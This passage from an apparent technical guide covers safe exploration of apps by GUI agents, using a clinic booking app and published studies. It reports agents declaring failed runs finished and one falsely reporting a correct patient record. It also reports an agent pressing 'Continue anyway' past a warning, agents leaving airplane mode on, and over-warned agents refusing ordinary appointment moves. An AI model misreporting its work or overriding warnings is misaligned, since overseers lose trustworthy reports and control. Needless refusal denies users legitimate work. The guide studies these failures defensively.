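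The region budgets are based on how much the explorer is likely to learn from a press and don't account for what the press might change. "Charge deposit" would count as functional, so the explorer would try it early, and returning to the parent screen would not refund the patient. Region budgets therefore need to be combined with a list of forbidden controls.

### How an agent's user differs from a tester

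Testers can worry less about side effects because they usually own both the application and its server. If Monkey fills a test database with nonsense, they can delete it. They can also make the application safer by adding a check for isUserAMonkey or disconnecting the service that sends texts. The clinic would need the provider's help to do any of this.

A tester is also looking for failures, so typing 400 characters into the phone number field is a good test and a crash is a useful result. Monkey has options to continue after a crash or a permission error in order to find more. The clinic wants to know how the application behaves in normal use, so its agent should enter ordinary values and stop when it meets an error.

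Testers also want to reach every page, because a bug could be anywhere. LLM-Explorer got credit for finding the page that lists a notes application's contributors, but an agent that manages appointments has no use for such a page. The clinic's developer can ignore overall coverage and check the agent's notes against a list of functions the job requires, so the agent doesn't need to visit some of the most dangerous pages.

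Finally, testers often run their tools after every change to the code, so a person can't watch each run. The clinic might explore its application once and then again after a major redesign, which is rare enough for someone to watch the agent for half an hour.

### A run configuration for the clinic

The settings below assume that the developer uses an emulator and a disposable account for an invented clinic.

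| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Clean snapshot, with the tester already logged in to the invented clinic |
| Allowed application | The booking application only |
| Allowed input | Taps, typing, scrolling and Back. No Home or call keys, and no swipes from the edge of the screen |
| Device permissions | Contacts, phone, text messages and location all revoked before the run. The agent chooses "Don't allow" on any permission pop-up |
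| Forbidden controls | The six permanent ones, log out, billing, support chat and any switch for test mode |
| Repeated content | One ordinary appointment, the cancelled one, the one with a deposit due, and the patient with only a landline |
| Delay | Two seconds after each action, or until the screen stops changing if that takes longer |
| Maximum steps | 200 |
| Maximum changes saved to the server | 18 |
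| isUserAMonkey signal | On, then off for a few repeated checks |
| Record | Every screenshot and action, saved outside the emulator |

UiAutomation can revoke the permissions automatically. Without them, the agent can't text or call from the tablet itself, but it could still make the provider's server send a text by tapping the reminder button, so that button is also on the forbidden list.

The limit of 200 steps is based on the number of controls. Each of the 42 controls that only navigate or display information takes about two steps to try, one to press it and one to return, for a total of 84. Each of the 12 reversible controls takes about six steps to change and change back, for a total of 72. Together these take 156 steps, which leaves 44 for wrong turns. At LLM-Explorer's speed plus the two-second delay, the whole run would take about 24 minutes.

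The limit of 18 saved changes lets the agent make and reverse one change with each of the nine reversible controls that affect the account. The network filter can count the requests that save changes as they pass. Monkey's limit on inputs and the region budgets of Han and colleagues would not limit saved changes specifically, because they count a press that opens a menu the same as a press that saves a record.

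The program should also stop the run early if any of these things happen:

- The invented clinic's name disappears from the screen, which could mean that the agent has switched accounts.
- A login page appears, or the application crashes.
- The agent leaves the booking application and cannot get back in two attempts.
- The tester's phone receives a text, which means that the forbidden list has missed a control.
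- Forty steps pass without a new screen.

Before the first real run, the tester should do a dry run. The agent proposes actions on a dozen screens, and the program logs them without performing any. The tester checks that the program would have blocked every forbidden control, including those labeled only with an icon. Monkey has a similar option that starts the application but sends no input.

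## Trying state-changing controls on test objects and undoing the result

The limits on a run keep the agent away from the worst controls, but some of the remaining controls still change data, and the agent can learn some of their behavior only by making a change. For example, the clinic's agent can't tell from the label "Room" whether a new choice saves immediately or whether the application rejects a room that is already taken.

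Lee and colleagues found a fact of this kind while testing the small programs that DroidTool writes for phone agents. A program for adding recipes to the recipe manager Broccoli failed because the application's database required a value for "favorite" in every recipe and the program didn't supply one, a mistake they discovered only when the program ran.

To learn such things with little damage, the agent can change objects that nobody needs, and then put them back as they were.

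### Three fixed tasks per application

Lee and colleagues' notes from exploration did not raise success rates, but the exploration behind them is a good model for limiting side effects. The agent gets the same three tasks in every application:

1. **Survey the screens.** The agent gets past any start-up pages, reaches the main screen and inspects its layout, navigation and main controls.
2. **Change one setting.** It finds the settings page, changes one safe and reversible setting, and checks that the new value appears on screen.
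3. **Take one object through its whole life.** It identifies the main kind of thing that users manage in the application, such as notes or contacts. It then lists the existing ones, creates a new one, updates it and deletes it.

The agent relaunches the application for each task and has to rely on what it can see. If it can't confirm on screen that a step worked, it must end the task as a failure.

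In the third task, the agent puts a unique run label in the new object's name so that nobody mistakes it for the user's own data. The label is most useful when something goes wrong. For example, if the agent creates a contact but gives up before deleting it, the contact's name shows which run left it there. The invented penicillin allergy described earlier had no such label, so an owner could have taken it for a real entry.

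Lee and colleagues describe the second task as ending when the agent has checked the new value, and they don't mention restoring the old one. This matters little in their sandbox, but a developer who copies the task should add that step.

The third task could also go wrong in some applications. In a messaging application, for example, users mainly manage messages, and creating one may mean sending it. The developer should therefore choose the kind of object before the run.

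When the agent has finished, a separate call to the language model turns the recordings into notes. A procedure gets into the notes only if the recordings show the agent completing it with a visible result, and the model may write at most eight procedures. Unfinished attempts go into a list of gaps.

The notes also keep separate lists of safe inspection routes and risky controls. The safe routes are paths the agent actually followed without changing anything. The risky controls may, for example, save, delete, send, share, purchase or publish something, or grant a permission. During deployment, an agent can use the first list to look around and the second to know when to be careful.

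However, the second list includes both buttons that save a setting and buttons that send a message. In the clinic, it would include all 18 state-changing controls, so the developer would still have to mark the six whose effects are permanent.

### Rules for testing on the agent's own objects

Lee and colleagues set stricter rules for testing DroidTool's generated programs. A language model plans a series of tests, each of which sets up the next. For notes, the tests read the existing notes, create a test note, read it back, update it, read it again, delete it and check that it is gone. For a setting, they record the original value, change the setting, check the change, restore the original value and check again.

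Several of their rules would also suit an agent that explores through the screen:

- The tests may change only objects that the same series created or that somebody has marked as belonging to the tests.
- If there is no such object, the model must skip the test and describe the object it would need. It may not use one of the user's objects instead.
- The model may not get around this with an invented identifier such as 9999. The program would return an error, which is harmless but doesn't show that the program works.
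- The tests should include "delete all" and reset functions only if there is nothing to delete or everything there belongs to the tests.
- The model should not leave out Wi-Fi or airplane mode for fear of losing the connection. It should record the original state, make the change and restore it before the series ends.

The last rule would have helped GUI-ReWalk, whose agent turned on airplane mode and left it on for later sessions.

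The agent receives only programs that have passed a test. An exploring agent can similarly mark controls it could not try as unknown, instead of guessing what they do.

Creating test objects also lets the developer test more. Of 121 programs, 113 passed when the tests ran as a series. Only 82 passed when each test started from a clean state, probably largely because a program for deleting a note then had no note it was allowed to delete. Lee and colleagues also tested the programs against an imitation of the device, and 101 passed. But a faulty imitation led them to discard a working search function for the note-taking application Joplin.

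These results come from applications that keep their data on the device. Each group of programs started from a fresh emulator snapshot, so any test objects left behind by one group didn't carry over to the next. When a test fails, the tests that depend on it don't run, so if the deletion depends on an update that failed, the test object stays. In an account on a provider's server, it would stay permanently. The deletion should therefore depend only on the object's creation.

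### Four ways of going back

People use "undo" for several different things, and they leave different traces.

| Way back | What happens | Example | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo command | The application reverses its latest edit | Undoing a deleted paragraph | The edit in the document's history |
| Restoring a recorded value | The agent enters the old value again | Setting an appointment back to 10:00 | A new "last changed" time, and any notices that the two changes triggered |
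| Recovery from a trash folder | The application returns a deleted item | Bringing back a deleted note | Broken links to other records |
| Compensation | A second action makes up for the first | Sending a cancellation notice or refunding a payment | Both actions |

Trash folders can also leave the agent's clean-up incomplete, because a deleted test note may stay in the trash for weeks, where a search could still find it. Deleting one object can affect others. In the photo application PhotoNote, according to Lee and colleagues, deleting a post may require removing its comments and likes, so restoring the post alone would not bring everything back.

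*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people judge an agent's actions after they happen, provided that they can undo the actions or limit the damage. One of its examples of undoing is deleting a Slack message that the agent has sent, which is closer to compensation because somebody may already have read it. Another is saving a copy of an email before deleting it, so that the email can be restored.

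For actions that nobody can undo, Patil and colleagues suggest "damage confinement", such as letting the agent read email but not send it. During exploration, the viewer role and the list of forbidden controls limit damage in the same way.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines reversibility strictly. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that performing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the outside world as it was before. *Can You Undo It?* gives three conditions for this kind of exact restoration:

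1. Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent has permission to write it back without anyone's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of changes may meet the first condition but does nothing for the other two.

Few actions seem to meet all three. The draft ratings in *Can You Undo It?* cover 536 functions that agents can call directly in other software, and 203 of these do more than read. Only 31 of the 203 are rated as exactly restorable, while 115 are in the most severe class. One of the researchers then reviewed a sample that included all 31 and rated only two functions as exactly restorable. The evidence is rough, since an AI system proposed most of the reviewer's ratings, but it suggests that people who call an action reversible are often too optimistic.

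Compensation comes from database design. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes sagas, a method that breaks a long operation into small steps and gives each step one compensating operation that can undo its side effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires developers to specify the compensation when they permit an action, and to explicitly authorise any action that has none.

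An exploring agent can follow a simpler version of this rule by writing down how it will undo the result before it presses a control, and leaving the control alone if it doesn't know how. The developer will usually have to build this in. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

Restoring a recorded value can also erase somebody else's later change, as restoring a server backup can. In the file experiments of *Can You Undo It?*, a safer procedure restored the saved copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The clinic's agent can apply the same check to a single field. If it changed the room from 2 to 3 and now finds 4, somebody else has changed it since, and the agent should leave the 4 in place and report the change.

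### How well agents get back from a wrong state

All of these methods assume that the agent can carry out the return correctly. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested this with five models on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, two benchmarks of desktop tasks. Each test case works as follows:

1. An agent completes a task. The researchers replay its recorded actions three times and keep the recording only if the task succeeds every time.
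2. They choose a point partway through as the target.
3. From there, an agent that uses the same model deliberately goes off course, by one step in most of the short tests and up to five in the longer ones. The researchers keep only the cases that end in a wrong state.
4. The agent under test gets a limited number of steps from the wrong state.
5. A program then replays the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts as a success only if the task now succeeds and the recovered screen was almost identical to the target.

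In the first condition, nobody told the agent to go back, and it continued with its task. The table shows how often it returned to the target state on OSWorld.

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
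| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

These rates probably make the agents look worse than they are, because the test may count an agent as failing if it corrects its mistake and moves on with the task instead of returning to the earlier state. This would explain why the first three models did worse with more steps. But the strict test is the right one for exploration, where the aim is to leave things as they were.

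In the second condition, the agent got an instruction to go back and a screenshot of the target. Its success rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. The gains were much smaller for UI-TARS and EvoCUA, two models trained specifically to operate computers. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on recordings that only move forward may have weakened these models' ability to go back. Even the best models failed in many cases.

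Developers should not expect an exploring agent to undo its changes unprompted. The program should follow every change with a separate step for restoring the original state, and give the agent the screenshot and value recorded before the change.

A matching screenshot does not prove that the agent restored the earlier state. Bang and colleagues compared their two checks, a matching screen and a successful replay, with human reviewers' judgments. When only one check passed, the reviewers judged the recovery a failure in 81.2% of cases. During exploration, the agent can check the result by reopening the restored record and reading the stored value.

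A failed recovery can also mislead the agent. In one presentation task, the agent clicked an alignment button without first selecting the text, because the pointer happened to be over the button after the recovery. When Bang and colleagues added recovery attempts to whole tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.27% to 71.81%, a difference about as large as the spread between its runs. EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.88% to 51.55%. The researchers attribute drops like this to failed recoveries that took the agent further off course.

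Newer models may do better, but all the tests ran on virtual machines, and none measured whether an agent can deal with a text message or a payment once it has been sent.

### The clinic's 12 reversible controls

None of the clinic's 60 controls adds a patient or an appointment, so the agent can't create these itself. The developer sets aside one invented patient and one appointment in the disposable account, and puts the run label in the patient's name and the appointment's note. For each control, the agent then does the following:

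1. It checks that the label is on the open record.
2. The program saves a screenshot and copies the current value from the accessibility tree. A long text that the model retypes from memory could come back slightly different.
3. The agent states how it will go back. If it can't, it skips the control.
4. It enters an ordinary new value, saves it and reopens the record to see what happened.
5. It checks that the field still contains its own value, then restores the old one.
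6. It reopens the record and compares the value with the saved copy.

Some controls affect the whole clinic or the whole tablet, so there is no test object for them.

| Controls | Where the agent tries them | How it goes back | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment time, length, room, practitioner and note | Labeled appointment | Enters the recorded value | Notices to the tester's phone |
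| Arrival status | Labeled appointment | Selects the old status | An arrival time that stays in the record |
| Patient's phone number | Labeled patient | Enters the recorded number | The new number must also belong to the tester |
| Saved filters | A filter that the agent creates | Deletes its own filter | Another filter with a similar name |
| Opening hours | Whole invented clinic | Enters the recorded hours | Appointments that fall outside the new hours |
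| Wording of reminders | Whole invented clinic | Pastes the saved text | Automatic reminders that go out with the test wording |
| Alert sound and text size | Emulator | Selects the recorded value | The snapshot also restores these |

The earlier step limit allowed six steps for each of these controls, plus 44 spare steps. Reopening records would take two extra steps per control, using 24 of the spare steps. The limit of 18 saved changes leaves no room to retry a failed restoration, so the developer should either raise that limit slightly or have the agent stop and report the problem.

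In the clinic's real account, the same trials would be riskier. The labeled appointment would take a slot that a patient could have booked, and a change to the opening hours would affect the public page until the agent reversed it.

### Why the other six need a disposable account or a person

Recording the old value is not enough to undo most of the six permanent controls. The clinic can refund a deposit, for example, but the patient's bank statement will show both payments. Re-entering a deleted patient's name and number would not restore their visit history.

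A test object can make some of these controls safer to try, even in the real account. If the labeled patient has the tester's phone number, a reminder to that patient reaches only the tester. But the agent might have the wrong record open. Somebody can change that patient's room back, but nobody can unsend a reminder. Other controls can't be limited to a test object. For example, "message all patients" reaches everyone on the list.

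The agent should therefore try the six controls only in the disposable account, in a separate session after the other 12. The developer can remove one control at a time from the forbidden list and watch the tester's phone after each press. In the real account, a person should operate these six controls and can record the steps for the agent.

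## Checking the account and the agent's notes afterwards

During a run, the agent checks the fields it meant to change, but it can't check for changes it never noticed, such as a setting that a stray tap switched off. So somebody has to compare the whole account with its earlier state after the run. The agent's notes need checking too, because the agent will act on them in real accounts.

### Comparing the account before and after

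The comparison has three steps:

1. **Take an inventory before the run.** Once the invented records are in place, the tester exports the patients and appointments to a file. Exports usually contain only current records, so the tester also takes screenshots of the other pages, such as opening hours and the wording of reminders.
2. **Take the same inventory after the run**, using the same login, date range and filters. If the second export covers a shorter period, appointments will seem to have disappeared.
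3. **Compare the two by record number.** A short program can list the records that appeared, disappeared or changed. Comparing row by row doesn't work, because one new patient shifts every row below.

This comparison won't reveal a change that the agent made and then reversed, unless the export includes a "last changed" time. It also mixes the agent's changes with the application's own. To separate them, the tester can take two inventories an hour apart before the run, while no agent is active, and note what the application changes on its own.

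The tester then checks places that an export rarely covers, such as the audit log, which records who changed what and when. The log is most useful if the agent has its own login, because its entries are then easy to identify.

| Place | What to compare | What the tester can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sent items | Sent messages, drafts, and the tester's phone and inbox | Messages that the provider's server sends by itself to other people |
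| Audit log | All entries since the start of the run | Actions that the application doesn't log |
| Settings | Screenshots of every settings page | Pages that the tester's login can't open |
| Permissions | Device permissions, invited users, shared links, connected applications | Copies that somebody made while a link was open |
| Subscriptions | Billing page, free trials, marketing consents | A free trial that starts charging next month |
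| Synchronised devices | Calendars, contacts and files on other devices that use the account | A device that was switched off and synchronises later |

Some effects take time to appear, so the tester should repeat the check a day later. For example, an automatic reminder containing the test wording might go out the next morning.

### How benchmarks automate the comparison

Benchmark developers run their own copies of applications, so a program can read the database directly. AppWorld (Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that write code instead of using the screen. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail and Amazon, with 101 database tables and about 370,000 rows. After each task, a program checks the final database against several conditions that people wrote. A condition can require a particular change or require that other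 data stay the same.

Newer benchmarks apply similar checks to agents that use the screen or a browser. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) specifies for each task which changes the agent must make and which data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read and the agent also marks an unrelated message, the run fails. An agent exploring without a task has no required changes, so any change to the data would count against it.

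The same work shows why the agent's own report is not enough. Yin and colleagues disturbed the websites, for example by returning a success message for a save that never happened. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the disturbed runs it declared finished had failed. Ordinary websites give false success messages much less often, but an agent that deletes its test record should still reload the list to check that the record is gone.

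*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest benchmark to the clinic, with 28 tasks in Windows programs, some of them for dental practices and clinics. It runs the agent on a fresh virtual machine and compares the machine's state before and after the run. For patient records, the check accepts only the intended changes to the database.

The table shows the results with instructions written by experts. The task counts come from the published percentages.

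| Model | Completed correctly | Failed without damage | Wrong result or unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

Each model tried each task once, so small differences mean little. The last column also overcounts side effects because it includes runs in which the agent only returned a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 left no damage mainly because it completed almost nothing.

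In one run, an agent added a new dental patient and reported success. The record looked plausible, but the database held the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Counting patients would not have revealed the error, so the clinic's tester also needs to compare individual fields.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on business tasks. For each of its 507 cases, a program compares the final database with a correct version and lists the fields that differ. This also catches duplicates, such as a second support ticket for one complaint.

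### When the check itself is wrong

Automatic checks sometimes reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. OSWorld's checks had rejected valid solutions in eight of 57 cases. WorkArena, which checks particular records and fields, had no wrong verdicts among 24. This is encouraging for field-by-field comparison, though 24 cases can't rule out an error rate of about one in eight. The audit did not include any passes, so it can't show how often a check overlooks damage, which matters more here.

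A check can also give the wrong result if another step changes the data first. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function reset the database, replayed the correct solution, and never restored the agent's final state. A separate program that read the database afterwards got the correct solution's result instead of the agent's. In a test of this fault, an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check.

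The clinic's tester could make a similar mistake by loading the clean snapshot before taking the second inventory, which would erase any changes on the tablet. The tester can also check the comparison beforehand by changing one appointment by hand and confirming that it appears in the list of differences.

In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a program compares the changes somebody approved with the changes that took place, so it detects an unrequested change even when the agent has achieved its goal. Where the researchers control the database, the program can compare the result before saving it, so a rejected change never takes effect. With a remote service, the program has to read the record back after the change, and any change the service has already applied stays in place. The clinic has to check this second way because it doesn't control the provider's server.

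The comparison takes a median of 2.92 milliseconds for 500 changes, so most of the clinic's effort would go into collecting the two inventories.

### The clinic's before-and-after table

Suppose the agent has finished trying the 12 reversible controls in the invented clinic. The application has an audit log and records an arrival time when somebody marks a patient as arrived.

| Item | Before | After | Result |
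|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 10 | No change |
| Test appointment, time | 10:00 | 10:00 | Restored |
| Test appointment, note | "Run 7" | "Run 7, bring X-rays" | Leftover that the tester can remove |
| Test appointment, status | Expected | Expected | Restored |
| Test appointment, arrival time | Empty | 14:12 | Leftover that the tester can't remove |
| Changes in the audit log since the start | 0 | 17 | One fewer than expected |
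| Texts on the tester's phone | 0 | 0 | Nothing sent |

The agent should have made 18 changes, two for each control that affects the account. The log lists only 17 because the agent never restored the note. The tester can restore it by pasting in the old text.

The arrival time is harder to undo. The agent set the status back to "expected", but the application kept the time and has no button to clear it. This harms nobody in the disposable account, but in the real account the clinic's statistics would include a patient who arrived more than four hours late. The receptionist would have to tell whoever compiles the figures to leave out the appointment, which they could identify by its run label.

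### Removing leftovers safely

Cleaning up also changes the account and, if done carelessly, can do more damage than the run did. The tester should delete an item only if it appears in the list of differences and the recording shows the agent creating it. A run label helps identify these items, but the agent may have typed it into the wrong record. After the clean-up, the tester takes a third inventory and compares it with the first.

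When the disposable account is no longer needed, closing it may remove everything at once. The tester should first save the inventories and audit log, cancel any trial and withdraw any published slots. The provider may keep backups after the account closes, which is another reason to use invented patients.

### What can be wrong with the notes

The agent's notes can outlast the account they came from, and they can cause three kinds of problems.

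If the agent looked at real records, its notes and screenshots may contain patients' names. The note "Search for Maria Lopez to find the phone field", for example, describes a useful step but names a patient. The developer should replace names and numbers in the notes with blanks, and delete the screenshots once they are no longer needed for the account check.

A test account can mislead the agent into writing a wrong description, as with the deposit button described earlier. To find such mistakes, the developer can have the agent repeat each procedure in a fresh session, in the disposable account, and compare the result with the note. Each note should also state the date, the version of the application and whether the agent observed the effect or guessed it.

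A procedure in the agent's notes can work and still be unsafe. Suppose the agent moved a test appointment to a time outside opening hours and pressed "Continue anyway" when a warning appeared. The move succeeded, and the agent wrote that step into its notes. In the real account, the same button might dismiss a warning about a double booking. Repeating the test would not reveal this risk, so a person has to read the procedures.

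### SkillHarness: storing warnings with each procedure

*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to keep unsafe routes out of the notes. The agent proposes its own goals as it explores, favouring kinds of action that its notes don't yet cover, such as creating, searching or deleting. A language model then reviews each recording of this exploration and saves or improves a skill.

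| Part of a skill | What it contains | Invented example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The purpose of the procedure | Move an appointment |
| Success pattern | Steps that worked, and how to recognise success | Open it, choose a time, save. Done when the reopened record shows the new time |
| Lesson | What went wrong in a failed attempt | Choose the practitioner first, or no times appear |
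| Risk guard | A condition that must hold before the agent uses the skill | The patient has agreed to the new time |
| Action template | Clicks and typing, with blanks for particular values | Open {appointment}, choose {time}, press "Save" |

During a later task, the agent checks the guards against the current situation. If a guard doesn't hold, the agent sets the template aside and works out the next step itself. The guards depend on a safety policy that the developer supplies. Without one, the system may detect risks during a run but doesn't save them.

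Chen and colleagues measured safety with the "unsafe skill rate", the share of learned skills that break the safety policy at least once. They compared SkillHarness with two earlier systems on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow rules in GitLab and in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customers.

| System | Skills learned | Unsafe skills | Unsafe skill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
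| ASI, which learns from successful runs of set tasks | 16 | 12 | 75.0% |
| SkillWeaver, which proposes its own tasks | 39 | 17 | 43.6% |
| SkillHarness | 46 | 1 | 2.2% |

The paper reports a 57.1% reduction in the unsafe rate without showing the calculation. The figure equals the average of the gaps with ASI (72.8 percentage points) and SkillWeaver (41.4 points). The unsafe rate is about 97% lower than ASI's and 95% lower than SkillWeaver's. SkillWeaver is the fairer comparison for exploration because it also chooses its own tasks.

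The difference is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but the measure is narrow. It uses the same policy from which SkillHarness derives its guards, so it wouldn't count a danger that the policy leaves out. The paper is also inconsistent about who judged the skills. The main text describes manual review, while the appendix describes analysis by a language model.

The rate also covers only the notes. SkillHarness explored each site for 30 rounds, and its goals could include creating or deleting records, but Chen and colleagues don't report what changes remained on the sites afterwards. The instructions do tell the agent to reject goals that need a login on a real website.

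The choice of notes also affected later work. A GPT-5.4-mini agent with no skills completed 11.5% of the benchmark's tasks without breaking a rule. SkillWeaver's skills lowered this to 8.2%, and SkillHarness's raised it to 26.4%. Chen and colleagues warn that new kinds of risk can still get past the guards.

### Harmless notes can make an agent less cautious

Notes can make an agent less safe even if every procedure in them is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents collect notes while doing ordinary web tasks. They then gave the agents harmful requests from the BrowserART benchmark and measured how often these produced harmful behaviour.

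A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the notes with extra general instructions of the same length.

| Model | No notes | With notes | Same length, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

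The rate of unsafe behaviour rose for every model with notes and barely changed with the extra instructions, so the content of the notes was probably responsible. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which GPT-4o had changed from safe to unsafe behaviour. They attributed half to general procedures for completing tasks and another 45% to steps that were harmless in their original setting but risky in the new one. Giving the agent more notes at a time increased unsafe behaviour further.

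These notes came from assigned tasks, and newer models may react differently. But notes from exploration also mainly describe how to do things, so the effect could well occur with them too. Lee and colleagues saw a small drop in safety with their exploration notes, but it could have been due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding examples of refusing largely stopped the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. In the clinic, an agent with too many warnings might refuse to move an ordinary appointment. The developer can limit both unsafe behaviour and needless refusals by giving the agent only the notes it needs for the current task, and by testing it on some requests it should carry out and some it should question.

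### Notes that no longer match the application

Correct notes can become wrong when the provider updates the application. Han and colleagues compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular applications. Only 44% still had exactly the same steps. In the others, the update had, for example, added or removed a step, moved the starting point or renamed a control.

To test how models cope with this, they gave small models one correct set of notes for each task and five altered versions. Some models had ordinary training on choosing actions. Others had also learned to decide whether to follow the notes, use part of them or ignore them. The table shows how the notes changed Qwen3-VL-8B's share of correct steps, in percentage points.

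| Notes | Ordinary training | Trained to judge notes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +13.1 | +20.4 |
| Correct but reworded | +4.9 | +15.5 |
| Irrelevant steps added | +3.7 | +11.8 |
| Steps missing | −1.6 | +9.0 |
| Wrong from partway through | −3.7 | +8.2 |
| For a different goal | −1.6 | +6.1 |

The test had 245 steps, so a loss of 1.6 points is only four steps. The gains from the special training may also be inflated. Oddly, even notes for a different goal seemed to help. The specially trained models always had notes during training, so they may do unusually badly without any, which would make every kind of note look useful.

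Whole tasks are a harder test. On 144 tasks from three phone benchmarks, notes lowered the success rate of Qwen3-VL-4B with ordinary training by 6.2 to 10.3 points. These averages include the deliberately altered notes. With the special training, the effect of notes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points on AndroidWorld to a gain of 7.7 on MobileWorld.

The specially trained models were good at recognising notes they could follow after a real update, averaging 91 out of 100. For notes that were partly wrong, they averaged only 59. Partly wrong notes are likely after an update, since a redesign often moves one button and leaves the rest unchanged.

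The clinic's developer should therefore not rely on the agent to notice outdated notes. When the version number changes, the developer can use the disposable account to retest the procedures, starting with those that save something.

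## Exploring live websites to collect training data

Some developers send agents to thousands of live websites they never intend to use, then train new models on the recorded trajectories. The owners of these sites didn't ask for the visits and usually don't know about them, so any lasting change is a side effect. The developers also can't see the sites' exports or audit logs, so they can't make the before-and-after comparison that the clinic's tester made.

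### Acting first and writing the task later

A training example pairs an instruction, such as "find a lasagne recipe", with the steps that carry it out. A developer can have a language model invent the instruction and then have an agent attempt it. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with this order. A model that has seen only a site's front page may write an instruction that sounds reasonable but isn't possible there. It also can't mention anything deeper in the site, such as a particular contributor to a software project. If the agent acts first and a model then writes an instruction to match, the instruction is possible by definition.

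Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, call this "reverse task synthesis". Their system works as follows:

1. A program works through the interface by fixed rules, clicking, scrolling and typing. It asks a language model, GPT-4o, only for suitable text to type.
2. For every action, the program saves the screen before, the action itself and the screen after.
3. GPT-4o describes each saved action as a small instruction, such as "click the dropdown to display options".
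4. GPT-4o then guesses a larger task that the small step could belong to, such as configuring the application's settings.
5. An agent carries out the larger task, and the program records its trajectory.
6. GPT-4o gives the trajectory a score *R* from 1 to 5, based on how completely and coherently it achieves the task.

During training, the program picks trajectory *i* with probability *R*ᵢ / (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ), where *R*ᵢ is the trajectory's score, so it is five times as likely to pick a trajectory with a score of 5 as one with a score of 1. Unfinished attempts stay in the data because the agent can still learn from their individual steps.

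The system therefore acts on the application twice. In the clinic, step 1 could text a reminder to one patient. GPT-4o might then write the task "remind tomorrow's patients", and the agent would send more texts in step 5. The repeated actions did no harm in the study, because Sun and colleagues used an Android emulator and websites built on WebArena's private copies. They say they are not concerned about effects on the system because the environments are virtual.

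The method worked well for 2024 models. After training on 1,000 of these trajectories, Qwen2-VL-7B completed 17.41% of the tasks in AndroidWorld. It completed 9.82% after training on 1,500 trajectories from tasks written in advance, and 0.89% with no extra training. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o attempt 500 human-written tasks. The resulting trajectories were less useful for training than the same number from OS-Genesis, partly because some of the tasks didn't fit the state of the application.

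### Four pipelines on live websites

Other developers have run similar systems on the open web. The table shows four of them.

| Pipeline | Live sites | Trajectories | Rules for the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav (2024) | 15 | 5,577 kept | No logging in or submitting content |
| Explorer (2025) | 49,000 addresses | 175,000 attempted, 94,000 successful | Stop at a login, a payment request or a robot check |
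| InSTA (2025) | 150,000 | 150,000 attempted, 7,463 kept | No tasks that need an account or change anything, and at most 10 actions per site |
| BrowserForge (2026) | About 203,000 | 203,238 attempted | No tasks that need registration, login or payment |

NNetNav turns an agent's exploration into training examples. Each run starts with a description of an invented user. After every four steps, up to a limit of 40, one model writes an instruction that fits the steps so far, and another judges whether the steps achieve it. If they do, the program saves the example and the agent continues, so one run can yield several examples. Otherwise the run ends, which avoids further clicks in aimless runs. In a smaller test on private websites, this rule had stopped more than 60% of the runs by the 16th action.

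However, Murty and colleagues also had an agent carry out each instruction two more times and kept the best of the three trajectories. Any instruction that changed something would therefore change it up to three times.

*Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two orders by starting with a vague task and refining it during exploration. One model looks at a site's home page, proposes the task and takes the first step. After each action, another model makes the task more specific. In the paper's example, "Find today's deals on Amazon" gradually becomes a task to proceed to checkout with a particular discounted router. At the end, a third model describes the whole trajectory, and a fourth checks whether it succeeded.

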